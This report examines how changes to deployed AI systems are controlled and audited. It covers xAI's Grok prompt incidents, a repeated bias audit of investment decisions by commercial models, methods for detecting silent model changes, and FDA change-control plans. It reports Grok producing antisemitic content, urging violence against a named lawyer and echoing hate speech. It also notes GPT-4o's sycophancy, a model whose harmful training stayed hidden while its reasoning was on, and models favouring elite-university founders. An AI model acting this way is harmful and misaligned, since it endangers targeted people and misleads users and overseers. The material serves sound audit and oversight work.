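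In those hours, Grok named Adolf Hitler as the person best suited to deal with Jewish people, and neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). It also told users how to break into the home of Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer, and assault him. Stancil told Saeedy there were hundreds of such posts. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission.

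xAI investigated by experimenting with the instructions, and blamed three lines in the old set. Willison (2025) quotes its explanation. The lines encouraged Grok to offend people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. As a result, Grok went along with hate speech already in a thread when it should have refused.

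Saeedy and The Decoder instead connect the posts with the rewritten prompt of 6 July. xAI removed the prompt's "politically incorrect" line on the night of 8 July, so the company may have suspected the prompt too. The timing gives some support to xAI's later explanation, because the line had been public since 6 July and the worst posts came on 8 July, after the software update. xAI also brought back a prompt allowing politically incorrect answers on 15 July, and The Decoder describes no second outbreak. Still, both sets of instructions were active at once and may have reinforced each other. The best evidence on the cause comes from xAI's own experiments.

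The incident also affected a newer model, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the incident and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI edited the prompts again to prevent this and published the edit on GitHub, as Willison (2025) noted on 15 July.

### Whether xAI's remedies worked

Publishing the prompts did not reveal the July problem. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison noted that the line about offending people was missing from the published prompt history. xAI was updating that history by hand, and he suggested that xAI publish each new prompt automatically. Automation would have helped only if it captured the full text reaching the model, including anything other software added.

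Outsiders were reading the published prompt closely. On the morning of 8 July, Fortune (2025) reported users' complaints that Grok had tilted rightward and described the prompt's instruction to assume that some media information is biased. By then, the unpublished instructions had been active for about nine hours.

xAI seems to have stopped publishing updates to its prompts later. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with regularly publishing its prompts and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading systems. But the company's GitHub page, now under the name SpaceXAI, shows that the company last updated the prompts there on 18 November 2025, though it updated other projects as late as September 2026. xAI changed its prompts at least four times between 6 and 15 July 2025, so it seems unlikely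 that it left them unchanged for almost ten months after that November update. By April 2026, Willison (2026) described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that published the system prompts for its chat products.

The published text was still useful to critics in January 2026, when users were creating sexualised images of real people with Grok. *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* reported that the safety instructions on GitHub were two months old. They prohibited help with child sexual abuse material, but also told Grok to "assume good intent" when users asked for images of young women. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that xAI announced technical measures on 14 January to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. These may have been filters outside the prompt, so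 the old text on GitHub does not prove that xAI hid an edit, but someone relying on GitHub could not have known whether it had.

The promised checks on edits are harder to assess from outside. By xAI's account, nobody edited the prompt on 7 July, so a rule requiring a second person to approve prompt edits could have been followed without preventing the problem. The rule was too narrow because it covered the prompt but not the other software that could add instructions to it. Less than eight weeks after the May edit, unreviewed instructions were again shaping Grok's replies. xAI said after July that it had deleted the old instructions, tested Grok on simulated versions of the posts that had caused trouble, and added further checks before release.

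The image scandal does not show whether those checks work. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November 2026, and Virginia alleges that they deliberately removed standard safeguards to attract users. SpaceXSI says it promptly tightened protections when people misused the tool. If Virginia is right, the company chose to remove the safeguards, and requiring a second employee's approval would not have prevented that.

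xAI's current rules still leave room for a prompt edit to escape a risk assessment. In the June 2026 edition of its framework, xAI (2026) commits to a full assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. It also says it "may" run smaller evaluations at certain points, such as the release of an updated model, a serious incident, or a change in the reasons for considering a risk acceptable. A prompt edit could fall under the last of these, but the framework does not name prompt edits, and an employee changing three lines might not think of it.

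The monitoring team did not prevent a long delay in July either. The update took effect at night, xAI said it noticed bad replies in the morning, and it did not disable the bot until mid-afternoon. In its first public statement, xAI thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping it identify problems quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). Relying on users makes some sense for a bot that posts in public, but it would work much less well for private chats, where xAI acknowledges that third-party reports are of limited use.

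### The four questions for Grok

There is no public sign that xAI holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In both editions of its framework, xAI says only that it "references" the standard and considers it in annual reviews. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026) contains a security questionnaire but no ISO/IEC 42001 record. xAI could hold a certificate without listing it there, but it would have little reason not to disclose one. The answers below therefore suppose that xAI had a certification body.

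| Question | May 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Did xAI register it as a change? | Not through its review process, though it could later date the edit | Perhaps the software update, but not the instructions it restored |
| Did xAI assess the risk first? | No sign of it | Not for instructions that nobody meant to restore |
| How did anyone detect the trouble? | Users saw irrelevant replies | Users complained, and xAI says it noticed bad replies that morning |
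| When would the certification body learn of it? | From the news within about a day, or at the next audit | From the news within about a day, or at the next audit |

The May edit would be an unusually clear nonconformity. An employee bypassed xAI's own review process, so the company had not controlled the edit as clause 8.1 requires, and the auditor would not need to establish that the edit was "significant". Clause 10.2 would also require xAI to look into the February edit, because it was clearly similar. An auditor could reasonably ask what xAI had fixed after February, given that another employee could do much the same thing in May.

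The case of the restored instructions is less clear-cut. They were an unintended change, so clause 8.1 required xAI to review the consequences and limit the harm. It did both, but late. An auditor would do best to ask how xAI responded to the May edit. A thorough search for similar weaknesses would have covered every way text could reach Grok, and might have found the old instructions still in the code. But an auditor who came once a year on a random date would have had only about a one in seven chance of arriving between the two episodes.

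### What a yearly audit could have found

A yearly audit is more useful here than in the GPT-4o case. An auditor could have found xAI's weakness by asking who could change the live prompt and whether the software would accept an edit that nobody else had approved. These questions have factual answers, and the auditor can watch an engineer attempt such an edit on a test system. Finding OpenAI's mistake beforehand would have required an auditor to notice that a test was missing and argue that OpenAI needed it.

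Auditors can find a weakness in how prompts are changed before anyone exploits it, but they can't examine a retrained model before it exists. If one employee could change Grok's prompt alone in May, the same was probably true in January. An audit that winter could have prevented both the February and May edits if xAI had acted on the finding.

Sampling is also less of a problem, because prompt versions are short text files and a script could compare every version in the deployment log with the approval records. An edit that bypassed review would appear in the log without a matching approval. This works only if the log is complete and the person making the edit cannot alter it, which the auditor should check first. xAI may already have an outside auditor looking at some of this. It says that SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an independent auditor tests whether controls worked over a period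 of months, support its information security, but it does not say whether they cover changes to Grok's prompt.

An approval record shows that someone approved a change, but not whether it was wise. The 6 July rewrite followed a public complaint from Musk, and xAI published it, so an auditor would probably have found it properly authorised. But the auditor could not have learned how Grok would behave from even a perfect record of approvals.

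During the few hours in May and the sixteen in July, xAI needed software that rejected unapproved instructions, an alert when replies turned strange, and someone on duty at night with the authority to switch Grok off. No auditor could have helped during those hours, but one could check for all three safeguards in advance. An auditor could also ask xAI to hold a drill in which someone adds a harmless but unapproved line to a test copy of Grok, without warning the monitoring team, and times how long the team takes to notice and remove it.

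## A bias audit of commercial models repeated after one year

Users complained about GPT-4o, Claude and Grok because the answers were strange or plainly worse. A change in how a model treats different kinds of people is much harder to notice, since each user sees only their own answers. Somebody has to run the same test twice and compare the results to find such a change.

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated a bias audit of commercial models from five providers over 13 months. The findings matter in practice because New York City already requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of AI hiring tools, and the result counts as evidence for up to a year.

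### The test

Facchini asked each model to act as a venture capitalist. The model read a short pitch for an AI language-learning tool, decided whether to invest and, if so, named an amount in euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name, pronouns and university changed. Each of the 36 names suggested a man or a woman from one of six groups, such as French, Han Chinese or Roma. The university was either an elite one (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology).

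This gives 216 founders. Each model judged every founder 25 times, so one run took 5,400 calls. Facchini tested four models on 14 September 2025, six on 14 September 2026 and six on 18 and 19 October 2026. In October each model judged six pitches instead of one, which accounts for most of the study's 248,400 calls.

The models' preference for founders from elite universities is useful here because it is large and appears in every model, which makes a change in it easier to measure. Facchini does not claim that the preference is unfair, and an investor might have good reasons to care about a founder's degree.

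### One model under the same name

Of the four models from 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name a year later, as the pinned version gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. In September 2025 it offered founders from elite universities €16,950 more than other founders, and its average offer was about €121,000. A year later the gap was €12,966 and the average offer was about €116,000.

Facchini mostly reports such gaps as effect sizes, meaning the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual amounts vary. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect. GPT-4.1's effect was 0.47 in 2025 and 0.37 in 2026, a fall of about a fifth. If the amounts follow a bell curve and someone picks one founder of each kind at random, the elite founder would get the higher offer about 63 times in 100 in 2025 and 60 times in 100 in 2026, compared with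 50 if the university made no difference.

Nearly all of the fall came from the gap between Harvard and Utah, which shrank from €29,269 to €17,629. The gap between Oxford and Sussex fell by less than €500, and the gap for the Chinese pair changed little. An auditor who had tested only the British pair would have found almost no change.

Facchini also tested nine effects of university, gender and origin together for change. The joint test gave p = 0.005, meaning that if nothing had changed, differences this large would turn up about once in 200 attempts. An advantage for French names, for example, fell from 0.30 to zero. But none of the nine changes was significant on its own under the strictest test, which treats the 36 names as a sample of all possible names and corrects for making nine comparisons. With so few names, that test could reliably detect a change in the elite effect only if the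 change was about twice as large as the one observed, so the lack of significance is not good evidence of stability either.

Five weeks later, GPT-4.1 gave almost the same answers as in September 2026. Its elite effect was 0.38, and none of the nine effects had clearly changed. The difference over the year is therefore less likely to be just random variation, although one repeat is weak evidence of how much a model normally varies.

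The study cannot explain why GPT-4.1 changed. The prompts were byte-for-byte identical in both years, so their wording was not responsible. OpenAI may have altered the serving configuration or, less probably, the weights. The 2025 records do not include the model name returned with each response, so the only evidence that the responses came from GPT-4.1 is that the program requested it. Facchini also formed the hypothesis after collecting both sets of data, so the one-in-200 figure is weaker evidence than it would be for a prediction made in advance. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that GPT-4.1's pattern of answers changed, but weak evidence about which biases changed.

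### The models that replaced the others

Google and Mistral had retired their 2025 models by the second round, and Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek model, had withdrawn it from the service that Facchini used. The next table compares each provider's older model with its successor. A refusal to invest counts as zero euros.

| Provider | Older model | Elite gap | Effect size | Successor | Elite gap | Effect size |
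|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 (tested again in 2026) | €12,966 | 0.37 | GPT-5.6 Sol | €24,987 | 0.34 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | €32,141 | 0.42 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | €21,051 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | V3.1 | €31,421 | 0.24 | V4 Pro | €75,055 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | Large 2411 | €24,084 | 0.23 | Large 2512 | €19,691 | 0.51 |

In all four pairs, the overall pattern of the nine effects differed between the older model and its successor. Facchini tested both models on the same day only in the OpenAI pair. The other successors were tested a year after the originals, so some of the difference in those pairs could reflect changes in how the models were served.

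The gap in euros and the effect size sometimes change in opposite directions between a model and its successor. GPT-5.6 Sol's gap in euros is almost twice GPT-4.1's (though this difference was no longer significant after statistical correction), yet its effect size is slightly smaller because its offers vary more. Mistral's effect size more than doubled while its gap in euros shrank a little, because the newer model's offers vary much less. Whether a successor looks better or worse can therefore depend on which measure the auditor chose beforehand.

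The results for DeepSeek's successor would mislead an auditor more seriously, because the preference for elite founders had moved into the decision to invest at all. The gap in funding rates between elite and other founders rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. Among founders who received money, the elite advantage fell from €30,435 to €9,403, so a yearly audit that repeated last year's check on amounts would have recorded progress.

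The direction of the preference lasted. All sixteen runs with the language-learning pitch favoured elite universities, with effect sizes from 0.17 to 0.88. Across the six pitches in October, which included bookkeeping software and a physiotherapy app, the preference appeared in 35 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and 33 passed a strict statistical test. The three that failed all involved GPT-5.6 Sol. A 2025 audit's finding that these models favour founders from elite universities would still have been correct in October 2026, but its estimates of the size of the preference would have been out of date for most of the models.

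The five-week repeats also give reason not to read too much into a single comparison. Claude Fable 5.1's effect rose from 0.71 to 0.88 between September and October, and its gap in euros nearly doubled, to about €71,000. GPT-5.6 Sol's effect halved, but it had already swung from 0.27 to 0.42 within one run. Facchini repeated the test only once per model, so it is unclear whether Claude's shift was a lasting change or ordinary variation. GPT-4.1 was among the steadier models, which is partly why its result is more persuasive.

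### Two ways for a result to expire

Facchini distinguishes two ways an audit result can stop being true. In *version drift*, the name still refers to the same model, but the provider changes the serving configuration. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 in July 2026 is a documented case. In *product drift*, the provider retires the model or gives its name to a different one.

One of Google's models was a clear example of product drift during the study. Google released gemini-3.7-flash on 13 August 2026, with an introductory price that was to run until the end of the year. Facchini tested the model on 14 September. On 8 October, Google announced in its developer changelog that it had deprecated the model and was automatically sending requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash. The name had referred to the original model for eight weeks, the last 24 days of them after Facchini's test.

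A customer who did nothing would have kept getting answers, but from a different model. In Facchini's October round, the replacement, gemini-3.8-flash, favoured elite universities with an effect size of 0.61, compared with 0.41 for the original. It also favoured female founders more strongly, with an effect size of 0.47 compared with 0.25. That round requested the replacement by its own name, so the study did not test redirected requests.

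Google redirected gemini-3.5-flash in the same way that day, and had done the same in March with a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. It also maintains aliases such as gemini-flash-latest, but customers who use those have chosen a name that suggests change, unlike gemini-3.7-flash.

According to the theory built on this distinction, the strength of evidence depends on whether the measured property belongs to one model or a whole class of models, and on whether the organisation responsible for the system controls changes to it. Evidence is weakest when a company reports a result for one model that somebody else can change. Facchini tested only this combination, so the rest of the theory is sensible but untested.

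### How much notice customers get

Facchini read the public documentation and terms of the five providers and Together AI to see what customers can rely on, and classified 43 passages. Facchini did this alone, with help from a language model, so there is no second set of classifications to check these against.

| Company | Minimum notice stated before retirement | What happened to a model in the study |
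|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Fable 5.1 still in service |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | Only a removal date given for DeepSeek V3.1 |
| Google | None for stable models | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash; redirect of 3.7 Flash announced the day it began |

OpenAI and Mistral both gave less notice than they had stated. Customers learned on 14 October 2026 that GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later, on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's deprecation page allows a faster timeline for safety or compliance reasons, but gives no such reason for GPT-4.1. The page lists the same dates for GPT-4o and two smaller models, but GPT-5 and o3 got the full six months, so the shorter notice was not OpenAI's general practice.

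A company can also change the notice period it promises. On its current page, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. It had promised at least six months, subject to a footnote, in an older copy of the same page from its earlier documentation site.

None of the public contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same or that the provider will announce changes to it. Four of the six companies offer pinned versions. According to Facchini, only Anthropic promises without restriction that a pinned model will not change, and even that promise does not cover the serving configuration. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that its infrastructure configuration changes a few times a year and that these changes can alter a model's output. Large customers may have privately negotiated better terms.

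A customer needs enough notice to test the replacement model before switching. One of the study's own runs took a little over an hour, so three months is ample and even three weeks might do. Facchini stresses that no notice period covers the year between the two main rounds, but that seems the wrong comparison. The serious gap is in redirects announced on the day they take effect and serving changes that nobody announces, because customers cannot test either beforehand.

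### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) had already compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In a result that became famous, GPT-4 was asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime and was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made its best model worse.

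The critique *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* found that the test was flawed because all 500 numbers were prime. It tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Neither version usually did the division needed to find out. The model's default guess had changed, and this looked like a collapse in ability because "prime" was the only right answer on the original test.

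The critique's broader objection was that capability and behaviour are different. A model gets its capabilities mainly from a long and expensive first stage of training, which the developer rarely repeats. Developers often fine-tune the model afterwards, which costs less and shapes which of those capabilities it uses. In the code test, for example, the June version added explanatory text around its programs. The researchers counted those answers as failures because the added text stopped them from running, and did not check whether the code itself was correct.

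Chen, Zaharia and Zou later reported a corrected test with both prime and composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy still fell sharply, from 84%, which is much better than guessing, to 51%. The critique had used only composites without small factors, which are harder to recognise, and this may explain part of the disagreement.

The objection is a good one against claims that a model has become less intelligent, but it is much weaker against a bias audit, because the audit measures behaviour. A rejected applicant is no better off because the model was capable of deciding differently. Changed behaviour can also break a product as surely as lost ability can, a point conceded in the critique.

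The 2023 comparison also used two versions that OpenAI had dated and labelled as different. It showed what could happen to customers who used an alias, but it did not show that a pinned version had changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a more recent test by Kirgis and colleagues that used an alias. They tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Facchini's result for GPT-4.1 is more troubling because the customer had done everything possible to keep the model unchanged.

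### Detecting a changed model from outside

Repeating a full audit every day would be expensive, so researchers have looked for cheap ways to detect whether a model has changed before investigating what changed.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use the probabilities behind a model's first word. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest ones along with the answer. The test works like this:

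1. Send the single letter "x" many times and ask for one token each time.
2. Average the log probability of each candidate token over these requests.
3. Do the same later, and take the average absolute difference between the old and new figures.
4. Shuffle all the responses into two random groups, many times over, and count how often chance alone produces a difference as large.

The last step is necessary because the probabilities vary slightly with the hardware and with the other requests the chips are processing, even when nothing else has changed.

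Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. The researchers tried the test on 290 altered copies of small open-weight models. Given one changed and one unchanged model, the test ranked the changed one as more different about 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

They then watched 189 endpoints (each one model as offered by one provider) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Almost all affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be stable. When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

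The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes. They probably included GPT-4.1, which Chauvin and colleagues used to illustrate the method. If so, whatever altered GPT-4.1's investment decisions either happened after tracking ended in December 2025 or was too small or gradual for the method to detect. The researchers had set a high detection threshold to avoid false alarms and compared each day only with the one before.

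The method's main weakness is limited access to log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. A provider can also obstruct the test by disallowing such short requests. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a second method, from largely the same group, that needs only the text of the answer. It relies on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks among likely words. At temperature zero, most prompts produce the same first word every time. For a few prompts, two words are so nearly tied that tiny rounding errors decide between them, and the answer varies. If the weights change even slightly,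 the tie usually breaks and the variation stops. The researchers proved that as temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change disappears for an ordinary prompt but grows without limit for a tied one.

They find five tied prompts, sample each 50 times as a baseline, and then send each one three times per check. If a tie is exactly even, an unchanged model has a one-in-four chance of giving the same word all three times. The chance of this happening for all five prompts is about one in a thousand. The actual test uses a graded score, but these odds show why so few requests are enough. The test was almost as accurate as the first method, and hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

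Daily checks of 53 endpoints found eight lasting changes in 23 days. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them, showing that on 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for an older Mistral model to an entirely different model. The other seven have no such confirmation.

This method would be hard to use on the models that matter most here. Chauvin and colleagues monitored only cheap models, and they could not apply the test where a provider hides the model's reasoning, because they could not see the first word of that reasoning. The test also depends on a low temperature, but Google deprecated its temperature setting in July 2026, and Facchini notes that Claude Fable 5.1 does not accept a temperature setting.

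Neither method would have caught most of the earlier failures. Both are run through the API, but Grok's altered instructions were on X and the spring 2026 faults in Claude Code were in the product. The routing fault that affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests in August 2025 would also have been hard to find. If each request had the same chance of being misrouted, 24 hourly checks would have missed the faulty servers about 82% of the time.

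An alarm also doesn't show whether a change is harmful. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably a superficial difference in how software turned tokens into text. Someone still has to run a behavioural test, and that can mislead too. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked unaffected until 90% of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. A test in only one setting can therefore miss a change that appears in the other. Facchini ran GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning off, so the results may not hold for customers who leave it on.

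Kaplan also recommends comparing a model with itself before comparing it with a later version, to see how much the results differ when nothing has changed. Repeating the test several times in 2025 would have made Facchini's result for GPT-4.1 much easier to interpret.

### What carries over to a yearly certificate

Facchini tested models, not management systems. OpenAI may have registered and assessed whatever it changed in GPT-4.1, and the study gives no reason to think otherwise. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also differs from a bias audit in that it covers a developer's procedures. A developer can follow the same risk procedure while replacing every model, so a finding about the procedure can reasonably stay valid longer than a measurement of one model.

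The test results in a developer's files go out of date sooner. An auditor who reads a March bias test during a November visit learns how the model behaved in March. The auditor should check which version was tested and in what configuration, and could ask the developer to repeat the test on the live service. Each run takes roughly an hour, so the developer could finish before the visit ends.

Certified companies that build on another company's model have a harder problem. A hypothetical investment fund certified to ISO/IEC 42001 that used gemini-3.7-flash to screen pitches would have learned of the redirect on 8 October only if someone had read Google's changelog. It could not have assessed the risk beforehand, because Google announced the redirect the same day. The fund would have detected the stronger preference for elite universities only by repeating its own bias test, and its certification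 body would probably have heard nothing before the next surveillance audit. Clause 8.1 requires the fund to control outside services, so an auditor could fairly ask who reads the changelogs and what they do next. However, reading changelogs would not have revealed a shift like GPT-4.1's, which had no entry.

Outside detection could also help auditors find changes that a company never registered. An outsider could keep a log of suspected changes for a few dollars a year, and the auditor could compare its dates with the company's records. Developers could track the models that outsiders cannot test this way. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that providers build log probability tracking into their own monitoring, which does not depend on what the public API returns. An auditor could then pick an unexplained jump in the provider's log and ask what happened that day.

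## Rules for changes to medical devices and US government cloud services

Under ISO/IEC 42001, each developer decides which changes are significant. Two US regimes that also cover frequently updated software set more of the rules for changes in advance. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI-enabled medical device get a list of future changes approved together with the device. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use, sorts changes into classes and sets deadlines for telling customers about them.

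### Approving a change before anyone makes it

A device maker normally has to send FDA a new submission before making a major change to a device's intended use, or any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This is a heavy burden for a company that wants to retrain its AI whenever it has more data, so in December 2022 Congress created the predetermined change control plan, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (§ 360e–4 of the U.S. Code). A maker submits the plan with the device, and if FDA authorises both, the maker can carry out the planned changes without a new submission.

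The details are in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which FDA reissued in August 2025. It is guidance, so makers may satisfy the law in other ways. A plan has three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the changed device should reach. It also gives the expected frequency of updates and says whether software will apply them automatically.
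2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The maker sets the pass marks in advance.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will control the risks.

A developer certified to ISO/IEC 42001 might well have documents like these, but FDA reads a device maker's documents before the maker changes anything. If FDA thinks a test is missing, it can ask the maker to revise the plan, or authorise the device only if the maker withdraws the plan. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor who thinks a test is missing has no clause to cite that requires that test.

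A plan can cover better accuracy from retraining, compatibility with more scanners or cameras, and improved performance for a group of patients within the approved use. It cannot change the intended use. In one of FDA's examples, a program that analyses skin lesions may move to smartphones whose cameras meet set specifications. Its maker needs a new submission for the program to read thermal images or to advise patients directly instead of their doctors. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says that a plan doesn't allow "unrestricted model replacement".

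The maker has to follow the plan exactly, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses. In another FDA example, a maker retrains ventilator software as planned but has to test it against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. That change alone requires a new submission. If a maker departs from its plan and sells the device anyway, FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

FDA also requires device makers to run a quality system, and since 2 February 2026 its rules for that system have incorporated ISO 13485, the international management system standard for medical devices. For devices that need full premarket approval, the strictest route, FDA must refuse a plan if it finds that the maker's manufacturing methods or controls break the quality rules. FDA therefore treats a sound management system as a precondition and still reviews the device itself, whereas ISO/IEC 42001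 certification does not include a review of the model itself.

### A patient monitor that learns to predict

FDA's first example is a hypothetical intensive care program that analyses heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided the retrained model's sensitivity (the share of real episodes it detects) stays within a set margin of the original device's.

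FDA leaves the figures blank. Suppose the original model detects 90% of episodes and the margin is three percentage points, so the maker has to show that the new model detects at least 87%. If the new model detects 90% of 100 test episodes, its true detection rate could easily be six points lower, and the maker would not have shown that it meets the 87% minimum. With 1,000 episodes, the uncertainty shrinks to about two points.

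In the first scenario, the retrained model produces significantly fewer false alarms and its sensitivity stays within the margin. The maker updates the labelling, tells users, records the change and releases the model without a new submission.

In the second scenario, the retrained model has the same false alarm rate and sensitivity as before, but can now also predict instability before it begins. The plan contains no method for testing predictions. The maker wants to add the new ability to the device's approved uses, so the maker must file a new submission.

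This second scenario resembles frontier AI, where a new model often turns out to do things its developer did not plan. But in FDA's example the maker wants to advertise the ability. FDA does not discuss a maker that notices the ability, does not disclose it and sells the model for its old purpose. That might be tolerable for a monitor that only sounds an alarm, but it would matter much more for a chatbot, because any user can try an ability that the developer never mentioned.

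The monitor's maker compares each new version with the original device. If it instead compared each version only with the previous one, five updates that each lost three percentage points could lower sensitivity from 90% to 75% without failing a test. Section 515C similarly lets competitors compare a new product only with the version FDA authorised before any changes under the plan.

### Who uses the plans, and how one update performed

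Few makers of AI-enabled devices use predetermined change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them for 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher share, 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) found references to plans in 12 of 86 authorisations in the second quarter of 2026. The studies probably counted differently, since a public record can mention a plan in passing. Uptake may be rising, but even on the highest figure about five in six devices have no plan.

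Dabek and colleagues call the low use of predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) a missed opportunity and say the barriers remain unidentified, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. One barrier may be that a maker has to know in advance what it will want to change. Makers can instead use the special 510(k), a shorter submission for changes to their own devices. Innolitics counted 12 of these in the same quarter, including changes to outputs and patient populations that would often be hard to plan years ahead.

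For 90% of the plans, public documents listed the planned modifications, and for 72% they contained all four elements the researchers looked for. ISO/IEC 42001 audit reports, by contrast, are normally confidential.

There is much less evidence on how updates made under a plan perform. One example is Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease from chest scans. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues tested Fibresolve's second version on the same 300 patients as the first in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026). The update was a large technical change that added a second kind of neural network and used the patient's age, sex and lung capacity as well as the scan.

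Of the 83 patients with the disease, the first version identified 34 and the second 37. False positives among the other 217 fell from 29 to 26. These gains are too small to distinguish from chance, but the plan did not require an improvement. The new version had to meet the original's targets, which were to identify more than 30% of patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 80% of the others. It also had to be no more than ten percentage points worse than the first version. It passed both tests, though the ten-point margin is generous, at about eight of the 83 patients.

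The study shows that a plan can require a substantial update to pass a test fixed beforehand. It does not show that patients did better, and at least one author is affiliated with IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve. Both versions were tested on the same patients, which makes the comparison more precise, but a company that reuses one test set for update after update may gradually tune its product to that set.

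### What a plan could do for a frontier model

Fibresolve is used to answer one question, and the correct answer used to test it was supported by surgical tissue for 95% of the patients. A general-purpose model has no comparable set of correct answers. FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes, but one round of training can alter how a frontier model codes, flatters, refuses and gives medical advice. A plan covering all of this would be very long and would still omit abilities that nobody had thought of.

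A plan that covers a few known risks is more realistic. OpenAI's August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol scored 6.6 percentage points below the previous ChatGPT model on a difficult self-harm test. If OpenAI had committed beforehand to a five-point margin, the update would have failed, however reassuring the live trials looked. It might have passed with Fibresolve's ten-point margin.

It would also have passed against a baseline of the May version, which scored lower still. A fixed baseline prevents slow decline, but it lets a developer lose improvements made since. For safety behaviour, a developer would do better to compare each update with both the original version and the latest one.

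A plan would have helped with the April 2025 GPT-4o update only if it had included a test for sycophancy. A protocol written by OpenAI would presumably have listed the tests the company already had, and the update did well on those. An outside reviewer, including an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, could have asked about the missing sycophancy test, but a reviewer with FDA's powers could also have withheld permission until OpenAI added one.

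Abilities that nobody planned are harder to handle. A developer could test every new version for dangerous skills and treat any score above a set limit as grounds for a new review, even if it never intended to advertise the skill. This would fix the weakness in the patient monitor example, but only for skills that someone has a test for. If the developer released a more capable model every few weeks, its models would also keep exceeding the limits. FDA expects most changes to a plan to need a new submission, so the developer would soon be asking permission for each release again.

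Plans may therefore suit updates to an existing model better than new generations. A developer could adopt them within its AI management system without any new law. An auditor would still be checking the process, but could compare the result with a written baseline, margin and test. A missed pass mark would be a clear nonconformity.

### When the model inside a device belongs to someone else

FDA now has to consider frontier models directly because companies are building medical devices on them. FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* asked for comments by 19 October 2026. It is not guidance and proposes no policy. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA includes updates by the underlying model's developer among the ways such a device can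 change.

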